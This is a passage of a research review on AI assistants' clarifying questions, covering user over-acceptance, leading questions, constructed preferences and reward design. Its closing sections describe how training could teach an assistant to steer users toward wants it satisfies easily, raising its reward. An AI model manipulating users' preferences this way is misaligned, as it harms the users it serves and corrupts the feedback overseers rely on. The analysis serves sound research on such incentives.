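Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. To test clarifying questions this way, those people would need to bring their own requests, including some they haven't fully thought through.

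## Do people check answers less carefully after being asked?

Clarifying questions can improve an assistant's answer, but the user still has to read it and decide whether to use it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering questions first changes how people review the assistant's answer. After answering two questions, participants spent less time on the answer and accepted it unchanged more often, even when it contained a mistake.

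### A dinner for six in Chicago

The experiment used six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, finding an apartment or booking a dinner for friends. Each of the 180 participants made three of them with a chat assistant. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions.

Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For the dinner, six friends had to pay no more than $45 each for food and booking fees, sit at one table and split the bill six ways. The assistant could ask whether the user wanted a restaurant worth a long trip or one nearby, whether to eat early or late, and whether to pay in advance. It asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, but never about the requirements, because the user's request already contained them.

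The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Each participant received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a user who wanted a restaurant worth the trip might get one across town that charged $41 per person for food and $7 for the booking. The answer gave both prices correctly and matched the user's preference, but the total was $3 over the limit. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the chat, so participants could catch the mistake by adding up the prices. Mistakes were still fairly difficult to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement and only one caught a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

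After reading each answer, participants either accepted it unchanged or picked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to do with it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
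| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 30% |

The times don't include answering the questions, so the second group didn't necessarily finish sooner.

### Readier to accept, or worse at judging?

Participants accepted both faulty and correct answers more often after being asked questions, and the two increases were about the same size. They accepted correct answers 22 points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. So people became readier to accept an answer without becoming clearly worse at telling good ones from bad. They named the mistake somewhat less often after questions, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.14).

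How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. If 10 of every 100 answers were faulty and the acceptance rates stayed the same, users would accept about 13 more correct answers and one more faulty one after being asked questions. That is probably worthwhile when someone is buying earbuds, but not if the faulty answer is a menu with almonds for a guest who can't eat nuts.

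People who were asked questions may also have accepted more answers partly because the answers fit them better, so less checking may not explain the whole difference between 39 and 52 percent. After asking, the assistant followed the participant's choice, whereas without asking it picked one of the two options at random. People who got no questions therefore had more reason to want changes. They asked for changes based on their own taste for 19 percent of answers, compared with 11 percent among people who were asked. Someone who rejected an overpriced restaurant because they wanted one closer to home counted as rejecting a faulty answer, even if they never noticed the price.

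### Mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about

The location of the mistakes provides stronger evidence of less careful checking. In the group that answered questions, one faulty answer had a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other had a mistake in the remaining part.

| Faulty answers | No questions | Mistake in a part asked about | Mistake elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
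| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 23% | 37% |

Each of the 18 planted mistakes appeared equally often in the parts the assistant had asked about and in the other parts, so the result can't be due to some mistakes being harder to spot. When the mistake was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people did about as well as those who had answered no questions. The result is a problem for designers because a good assistant asks about the parts that matter most. For example, a host who has just told the assistant which sauce to serve might be less likely to check the sauce for nuts.

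Zheng and colleagues suggest that users take a completed exchange as proof that they have been understood, because it seems to establish common ground. If the assistant asks about the restaurant and then recommends one that fits the reply, the user may feel that the restaurant is settled, including its price. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. On a seven-point scale, those who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and rated their need to double-check its plans 5.1, compared with 5.7. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher, so the reassurance seems specific to the task. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) cites an earlier study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better.

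However, the paragraphs about those parts also matched what the participant had chosen. People may skim a paragraph that suits them whether or not anyone asked them a question first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

An experiment on financial advice separates the effect of personalisation from the effect of being asked. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), all 240 participants filled in the same questionnaire about their circumstances, values and personality. They ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values. Of this half, 59 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of the others, though they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy.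 Everyone had answered the same questions, so the difference came from how the AI used the answers. Personalisation might therefore explain much of what happened in the dinner experiment too. But the stocks had no correct ranking, and the participants answered a long questionnaire rather than two questions about a restaurant.

A more direct test would give everyone the same task and the same answer. One group would state their preferences in reply to questions, and the other would include them in the original request. If the first group still missed more mistakes, the questions would be the cause.

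Familiarity could also explain the shorter reading times, since participants had already thought about two parts of the decision before they read the answer. But it doesn't obviously explain why they felt less need to check.

At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24 percent of the cases where people said they had, they had kept the faulty paragraph anyway. Some may have misremembered, and others may not have minded paying $3 too much for an imaginary dinner. People might check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

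### Reliance on AI advice without any questions

People accept many wrong answers from AI even when it asks them nothing, as the 39 percent in Zheng's experiment shows. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a representative US survey of 1,503 people, likewise found that awareness of AI mistakes was high and that many people reported checking for them. People's reports of their own checking are evidently a poor guide to how many mistakes they catch.

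*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never said they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

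*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that discusses this experiment, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it seem more authoritative or complete. A clarifying question probably has an effect similar to that of an explanation, because it shows that the assistant paid attention but doesn't make the facts in the answer any easier to check.

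### Restating the requirements

An assistant could list the user's requirements next to its answer, separately from their preferences. *U-Define* (2026) gives a reason to separate them. In one version of its planning tool, users could enter their wishes only as flexible preferences, and several had trouble telling when a plan broke a rule. One complained that a plan received praise and five stars from the tool although it "broke some hard rules".

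But a list alone may not help much. Zheng's participants had the requirements in front of them and still accepted about half of the faulty answers after being asked questions. Putting each requirement beside the relevant facts would probably help more, for example "limit $45 each; food $41 plus booking fee $7". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar interface for web agents. The interface lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marks whether each requirement was met, and links each item to evidence in the agent's record of its work. The marks would have to be reliable, since a green tick beside an unmet requirement could discourage checking even more than a question does.

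### Marking what each part of an answer rests on

The assistant could also show which reply each part of its answer is based on, and which parts are based on an assumption. For the dinner, it might write "across town, because you wanted somewhere worth the trip" and "price not checked against your limit". The second note is more useful, because the first only shows that the assistant listened, which users may already take as a sign that the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as covered could have the same effect.

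The closest evidence is about linking a chatbot's statements to data, not to a user's replies. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated a chatbot's statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Some saw the steps and results behind each statement, some saw computer code, and some saw only the statements. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. People who saw the steps and results rated the wrong statements −2.17 on average, compared with 0.03 for those who saw code and 1.63 for those who saw only the statements. They also rated the correct statements higher than people who saw only the statements (2.79 compared with 1.11).

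A remedy should produce this pattern, but the test was easier than real use because the interface highlighted the mistakes in red, so the system had already found them. Law and colleagues also measured ratings rather than decisions, and the two can differ, since Zheng's participants sometimes kept a paragraph they said they knew was wrong.

### Prompting a check

The simplest way to prompt people to check an answer is to remind them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer questions alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. A line telling people to verify the advice helped them tell good advice from bad on reasoning questions from a law-school entrance test, but not when they estimated how many beans were in a jar. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the final answer generally made people rely less on the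 advice, whether it was good or bad. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

A more demanding prompt makes people think about the answer before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted mistakes. People accepted faulty work least often when they first had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. But they did clearly better only than people who were asked what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and not clearly better than people who saw no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt, so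 the experiment is weak evidence for using it.

Results elsewhere are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three prompts of this kind did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Frequent prompts can also be tiring. One person interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step an agent takes.

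These findings favour using a few specific prompts that are easy to act on, and having the assistant do whatever checking it can. Zheng and colleagues propose that it should check most carefully the parts it asked about, since users are most likely to miss mistakes there, though they didn't test this. If the assistant can find a problem by adding $41 and $7, it should find another restaurant instead of leaving the user to notice. The user can then focus on questions the assistant can't look up the answers to, such as "This sauce contains almonds. Can all your guests eat them?"

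## Can a question change the answer it is meant to find?

Clarifying questions can affect what users answer as well as how carefully they check the result. Suppose an assistant asks a host, "You'd like rice, wouldn't you?" A host who wants potatoes may say yes out of politeness or haste. Another, who hasn't thought about the side dish, may decide that rice would be nice. If the assistant instead asks, "Rice or potatoes?", a host who wants noodles may pick rice because noodles weren't offered.

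All three hosts get rice, but they won't be equally pleased. The host who already wanted potatoes misreported that preference and will be disappointed. The host who had no preference until asked may enjoy the rice as much as anyone. The host who wanted noodles may never realise that the assistant could have planned them. All three give the assistant the same answer, so it can't tell them apart.

A *leading question* has wording or options that make one answer more likely, regardless of what the user wants. The idea comes from the law, which limits when lawyers may ask witnesses such questions. Some of the best-known experiments on wording are also about witnesses.

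### What witnesses remember after a leading question

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for most of the students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The cars' real speed made less difference than the verb. The researchers knew the real speed in four of the films, and the students estimated 37.7 mph for a 20-mph crash and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40-mph crashes.

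A student who couldn't decide between 30 and 40 might have taken "smashed" as a hint, so these estimates alone don't show that the students remembered the crashes differently. In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash. The researchers asked 50 of them the speed question with "smashed", asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the rest. Even among students who had given similar speed estimates, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to report glass. Loftus and Palmer suggest that the verb had become part of the memory.

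Misleading questions can distort memory more when they come from a chatbot than from a questionnaire. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, in an online survey or in a chat. One misleading question mentioned a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had come on foot. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later remembered.

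| Before the memory test | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that responded to each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The chat format by itself seems to matter little, since the scripted chatbot had no clearly greater effect than the survey that same day. The more harmful chatbot used a language model to respond to each answer, and the researchers had instructed it to agree and add supporting detail. If a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' car. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, but one that responds to every answer with "Great choice!" does something similar on a smaller scale.

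Both experiments tested memory, not wishes. The researchers could check each answer against a film, but there is no such record of what a host wanted before the assistant asked. The experiments apply more directly to questions about missing facts. The wording of a question can't change whether Ana is allergic to nuts, but it may change what the host remembers about her. Asking "Ana had the almond cake last time, didn't she?" is dangerous because the host might then wrongly remember her eating it.

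### The habit of saying yes

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which researchers call *acquiescence*. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, explains it partly as a shortcut, since agreeing takes much less effort than working out an opinion. People take such shortcuts more often when a question is hard, when they have rarely thought about the subject, or when they are tired or don't care. A host answering a fifth question about table settings fits this description well. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, the tendency is also stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a form alone. It isn't clear whether a chatbot is more like an interviewer or a form.

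Some of the agreement in survey data comes from people who aren't really answering. Pew Research Center (2026) used "yea-saying" as one of three measures of data quality when it compared ways of removing bogus respondents from an online survey of 11,114 people. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes one pattern in an earlier study of yea-saying to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. A host planning a real dinner has more reason to answer properly, so survey figures may overstate how often users would wrongly agree with an assistant.

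Even so, an assistant that ignores the habit can badly misread a yes. Suppose 200 hosts type the dinner request, and the assistant asks each of them, "You'd like rice, wouldn't you?" Of the 100 who want rice, 95 say yes, but so do 60 of the 100 who want potatoes. Since 95 of the 155 yeses come from people who want rice, a yes should raise the assistant's estimate of the chance that a host wants rice from 50 to only 61 percent. If the assistant assumes that just 5 of the hosts who want potatoes would say yes, its estimate will rise to 95 percent.

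| | Real hosts | What the assistant assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rice-lovers who say yes | 95% | 95% |
| Potato-lovers who say yes | 60% | 5% |
| Belief in rice after a yes | 61% | 95% |
| Belief in rice after a no | 11% | 5% |
| Expected information gain | 0.14 bits | 0.71 bits |

The last row comes from the answer-based formula for expected information gain. With the real hosts, the uncertainty of the answer is 0.77 bits, of which 0.63 would remain even if the assistant knew what each host wanted, so the expected gain is 0.14 bits. With the assumed hosts, the formula gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, so the assistant expects about five times as much information as it gets. It will therefore stop asking too soon, and 60 of the 155 hosts who said yes will get rice when they wanted potatoes. A no is much more reliable, because few rice-lovers would contradict the suggestion.

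These figures are invented, and the effect in ordinary surveys is smaller. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites Krosnick's estimate of around 10 percent. If 15 of the 100 potato-lovers said yes, instead of the 5 the assistant expected, a yes would justify 86 percent confidence and the question would yield 0.54 bits. The assistant would still be overconfident, but it would plan the right dinner for most hosts. But a phrase like "wouldn't you?" may push people harder than a typical survey question does.

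### Simulated users who don't go along

Braun tested whether language models share the human tendency to answer "yes". Five models, including GPT-4o, answered questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, replacing the two options with a plain yes-or-no question increased the number of answers against the first option by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model, so the models leaned towards "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

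The models were giving one-word answers about contracts and similar documents, not playing users, and newer models may behave differently. A model playing a polite customer might agree too readily. But the usual simulated user has a fixed wish in its instructions and is never tired or embarrassed, so one told to want potatoes will probably ask for them even if the question suggests something else.

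If that is right, training with simulated users may not penalize leading questions. This is an inference, since Braun didn't train an assistant. When 95 percent of simulated users who want potatoes correct the assistant, "You'd like rice, wouldn't you?" reveals as much as "rice or potatoes?", and a reward like CIGAsk's, which depends on the reply, will be about the same for both. The assistant then has no reason to learn the neutral wording, even if nothing in its training rewards it for steering users. It would not meet hosts who go along with the suggestion until after its release. Developers could check for this by giving people and simulated users the same firm preference, suggesting to both that they want something else, and comparing how often each group agrees. They could then adjust the simulated users to agree as often as people do.

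### Options that hide other options

A list of options can distort people's answers even when it is worded fairly. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Some answered in their own words, and 35 percent of them named the economy. Others heard a list of five issues that included the economy, and 58 percent chose it. The second group could also name an issue that wasn't on the list, but only 8 percent did, whereas 43 percent of the first group gave an answer that wasn't among the five. Krosnick describes the same behaviour in other surveys, where people generally choose from the options offered even when the best answer is missing. So if an assistant's list includes rice but not noodles, a host who wants noodles will often choose rice without mentioning noodles.

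The election survey doesn't prove that the answers in people's own words were the true ones. Some voters may have cared most about the economy but forgotten it until they heard it on the list. But Krosnick also cites studies in which open questions gave more reliable and valid answers than lists, and reports that such questions work even for people who have trouble expressing themselves.

The name of an option can affect the answer too. In January 2002, 52 percent of people told Pew Research Center that President Bush should focus on domestic policy, and 34 percent chose foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 33 percent chose domestic policy and 52 percent chose the war on terrorism. An assistant that offers "plain rice or crispy roast potatoes" similarly influences the host's choice.

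These problems are especially likely with methods such as BED-LLM, because they can ask only questions with a fixed set of answers. BED-LLM's film questions included "none of the above", but real people may be less likely than simulated users to choose it.

### Wishes that form during the question

A *constructed preference* is one that forms while someone is asking about it and did not exist beforehand. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence that many preferences are like this. Much of it comes from gambling, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with two bets like these:

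| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

People first chose which of two bets they would rather play, one safer and one riskier, and about half chose each. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a *preference reversal*, because which bet people rank higher depends on whether they choose between the bets or price them. When people choose, they seem to look mainly at the chance of winning. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds.

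Reversals also occur outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 41 percent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, but they still found reversals after taking 13 possible objections into account and paying people special incentives. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets that repeated the choices, gave feedback and penalised inconsistency harshly, and a host planning one dinner rarely gets that much practice.

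An assistant could run into the same problem by changing how it asks. A host might choose a simple roast over an elaborate paella, yet be willing to spend more on the paella. If the assistant asks only how much the host would spend on each dish, it may conclude that the host prefers the paella.

Slovic quotes two other decision researchers, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who retell a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler write that the research they review fits the third umpire best. Slovic applies a similar view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Most hosts have eaten rice and potatoes often enough to know which they like, but they may have no settled view on how formal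 the evening should be.

### Is there a true answer to recover?

If people make up some preferences as they answer, there may be no existing preference for the assistant to find. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the preference labels that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference and that the label captures it. Researchers have put much effort into combining the labels of raters who disagree, but the paper argues that they should first establish whether the labels reflect preferences at all.

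Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers. These people may have had no opinion and given one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistent raters in two collections of ratings used in AI research. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases and shifted average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. So the results depend heavily on who the raters are, though this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

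They accept that many labels reflect real preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better, and they treat a preference formed on the spot as weak evidence rather than none. Someone who would choose rice in 75 percent of situations has a weak preference for rice, and an assistant can reasonably act on it. They worry more about answers that change with things that shouldn't matter, such as which option came first. In their view, a genuine preference tends to last, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person does and fit with the person's other attitudes.

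Other researchers think an assistant should also help people form wishes. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates small apps and uses marks, such as a question or an alternative layout, to show where the user might want something different. Twelve people used it for learning, writing and planning. They reported that 63 percent of the preferences they rated had come from seeing a mark and hadn't already been on their minds. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 writers sliders for adjusting the style of a draft, such as its formality or urgency. All 16 agreed that they had wanted to adjust these things, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the changes.

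Some of the writers already wanted something but had no word for it. One wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "formality" as what they meant. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't name the effect, and liked a slider labelled "dissonance". In these cases, the options clarified a preference that already existed in rough form. That is harder to argue for one of Kim's participants, who would probably have been satisfied with the original app if they hadn't seen the alternatives.

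Neither study shows that the suggestions were neutral. All the writers saw the same sliders on the tasks they shared, so they might have welcomed a different set just as much. A stronger test would be to give different people different suggestions, check whether they ended up wanting different things, and ask them a week later whether they still wanted them.

The answer to the dispute depends on which part of the dinner the question is about. There is a true answer about Ana's allergy, and usually one about whether the host likes rice. There may be none about how formal the evening should be, and then asking more precisely won't help the assistant find one. Slovic discusses a proposal that people who elicit such values should work as architects, building something they can defend, rather than as archaeologists, uncovering what is already there. He also reports the philosopher MacLean's concern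 that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains treatments, the doctor can't avoid influencing them. MacLean thought the doctor should do so consciously, without dominating them. He offered no simple rules for this, but thought it would take more back-and-forth than doctors normally allow.

### Asking without leading

Librarians have long worked on this problem. In *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, Goldin (2026) explains that people usually trim a question to fit what they think the library can supply. In 1986, Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published a method called *neutral questioning*, in which the librarian finds out what prompted the question and how the person plans to use the information, rather than guessing the subject. In Dewdney's field study, librarians who had learned the method gave more helpful answers. An assistant planning a dinner could ask "What's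 the occasion?" or "What would make the evening go well?" before mentioning any dish. This may suit hosts whose wishes are still vague, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it.

Even neutral questions have some influence. A host who has just written that the dinner is for a friend's promotion may start to want something grander. The evidence comes from requests for information, where tastes matter less. Under professional guidelines, librarians also restate the request and ask for confirmation, which gives people another chance to say yes too easily. An assistant could reduce this risk with a question that is still leading but prompts the host to look for mistakes, such as "I have rice, no nuts and an informal table. What have I got wrong?"

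When an assistant offers options, it should present them as alternatives and not as a statement to agree with, as Pew Research Center recommends for surveys. It could ask, "Rice, potatoes, something else, or no preference?" If the host picks "something else", the assistant learns that its list is incomplete, whereas "no preference" leaves the decision to the assistant. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, about a third of people gave an opinion when the researcher George Bishop asked about repealing a law that didn't exist, but no more than 10 percent did when they could choose "no opinion". But Krosnick also lists "don't know" among the answers people give to save effort, so some hosts will choose "no preference" about a dish they would have minded. For an allergy question, the assistant should offer "I'll check" instead of "no preference".

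The order of the options also matters, since people tend to pick from the top of a written list. Pew randomizes the order, which spreads the effect evenly over thousands of respondents but doesn't remove it for a single host. Asking an open question before showing any options should help more, because people who have just seen a list tend to mention things from it when they answer in their own words.

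Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking answers by asking again at another time or in other words. Suppose the assistant follows its question about rice with "You'd like potatoes, wouldn't you?", that hosts agree with this suggestion as often as with the first, and that the two answers are independent among hosts who want the same dish. Then 57 percent of hosts will say yes to both, which leaves the probability that they want rice at 50 percent. Another 41 percent will say yes to only one, and the assistant can be 93 percent sure that they want the dish they said yes to. Together, the two questions yield about 0.26 bits of information, still far less than the 0.71 bits from a single neutral question that 5 percent of hosts answer wrongly.

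Asking again is therefore better at showing that an answer is doubtful than at correcting it. It also tries people's patience, and CollabLLM's participants complained about repeated questions, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious. It can't reveal that the host and the assistant mean different things by "light" or "formal", because a host who understands the word differently can still give the same answer each time.

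An assistant could also allow for wording in its calculations. If it accounts for the 60 percent of potato-lovers who will agree that they'd like rice, it will raise its estimate of the chance that a host wants rice to only 61 percent after a yes. It will also calculate beforehand that the question would provide just 0.14 bits of information, and choose a better one. Choosing a better question is more useful than correcting the estimate, because the correction can't restore information that the wording has lost. Developers could measure the effect as Pew does, by giving two wordings to random halves of a group and comparing the answers. That would show how much the wording shifts answers on average, but not which hosts it swayed. To estimate how many potato-lovers said yes, developers would need another sign of what people wanted, such as the changes they later made to the menu.

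None of this works for a host who forms a preference while answering. If the host preferred neither potatoes nor rice beforehand, nobody can measure how often potato-lovers say yes. The assistant can still make it easy for the host to change course. Early in their research, Kim and colleagues found that polished designs discouraged people from asking for changes. One participant said that after seeing a finished version, nothing better came to mind. People found rough sketches easier to change. A short outline of one dinner with rice and another with potatoes may leave an undecided host freer to change course than a single complete menu would.

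## Could training reward steering users towards easier wants?

A badly worded question may accidentally change what a user wants, and training could lead an assistant to ask such questions regularly. If developers reward an assistant based on how pleased users are after the conversation, a question that moves users towards something the assistant does well will raise its reward. *Preference steering* means changing what users want, or say they want, in a way that raises the assistant's measured success. It can happen without the developers intending it.

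Suppose 30 of every 100 hosts want a set menu, which the assistant gets right 95 percent of the time. The other 70 want a dinner built around their own recipes, which it gets right only 60 percent of the time. If the assistant asks neutrally and follows the answers, its average score is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.705

Now suppose it asks "Shall I keep things simple with a set menu?" and half of the hosts with recipes agree. By what hosts now say they want, the score rises to

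0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.83

If the steered hosts get only 0.2 by their original wishes, the true value is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.565

| | Judged by wishes after the question | Judged by original wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Half of the recipe hosts steered | 0.83 | 0.565 |
| All of the recipe hosts steered | 0.95 | 0.425 |

To reach 0.83 without steering anyone, the assistant would have to get the recipe dinners right about 78 percent of the time. Learning to do that is much harder than learning to reword one question. If the leading question turns up by chance in a few practice conversations, training will make it more common because those conversations score highly.

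An assistant could also steer users by leaving a question out. A host who would love to serve their grandmother's stew but hasn't thought of it will happily accept the set menu if the assistant doesn't ask about family recipes.

### How a question affects the score

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, show how to spot such incentives before training begins. They diagram a decision with arrows from causes to effects. A decision-maker can have a *control incentive* on something if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score. In their example, a program chooses posts for a social media feed and earns a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the program may gain by changing them, perhaps because emotional users click more predictably. The path shows only that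 an incentive is possible. In the dinner example, the assistant would have no such incentive if it were equally good at both kinds of dinner.

A clarifying question can raise the score by telling the assistant what to cook, or by changing what the host wants and therefore how the host will judge the dinner. Developers want to reward only the first. For the social media feed, Carey and colleagues propose replacing real clicks with the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. An assistant's developers could similarly score each menu against what the host wanted before the first question. Steering half of the recipe hosts would then lower the score from 0.705 to 0.565.

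The remedy fails if the prediction includes the effect of changed opinions, so Carey and colleagues suggest learning it from users who have each seen only one post. They also warn that another incentive can cause the same behaviour. For example, if the reward penalises long conversations, as CollabLLM's does, the assistant may push the set menu because hosts who accept it end the conversation sooner. Developers would also need a record of what the host wanted before the conversation, and some hosts won't have known yet.

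### Whose wishes should count?

Even a perfect record of the original wish might be the wrong standard, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Reinforcement learning normally scores every action by a single fixed rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics so that the score depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. A person may therefore rate the same action differently before and after such a change.

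One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first such post he sees scores −100 by his wishes at the time, and each later one scores +100. If the AI adds up these scores, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives a positive total from the third post onwards. If the AI scores every post by Bob's final wishes instead, the total is positive from the first post. Using his initial wishes protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts as a believer and later has doubts, the AI will try to draw him back in.

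Fulfilling someone's initial wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious flaw in each:

| Whose wishes decide | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people early so that they are easy to please later |
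| The person's at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before the influence |
| The person's at the start | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
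| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the wishes the person might have, each of which must favour the AI's help over none | Often permits the AI to do nothing |

The last standard is the safest. It would allow an assistant to warn a host about almonds, since any host would welcome the warning, whatever they wanted. It would forbid steering the recipe hosts if they could have cooked a dinner worth more than 0.2 on their own. But it would also forbid a lot of ordinary advice, because some possible version of the host would object.

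Carroll and colleagues point out that good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. A host who gave up the family recipes under pressure could have the same scores, before and after, as a host who discovered that they enjoyed a simple evening. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to look at how the assistant changed the host's mind.

Their analysis also points to a problem with training over whole conversations. Methods such as CollabLLM base the reward on the next several messages because the benefit of a good question comes later. Steering users can also raise the reward later, so the same training can teach both. Rewarding single replies gives the assistant less opportunity to learn either, but it isn't a dependable safeguard, because some influence works immediately and its harm appears only later.

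### Learning from simulated approval

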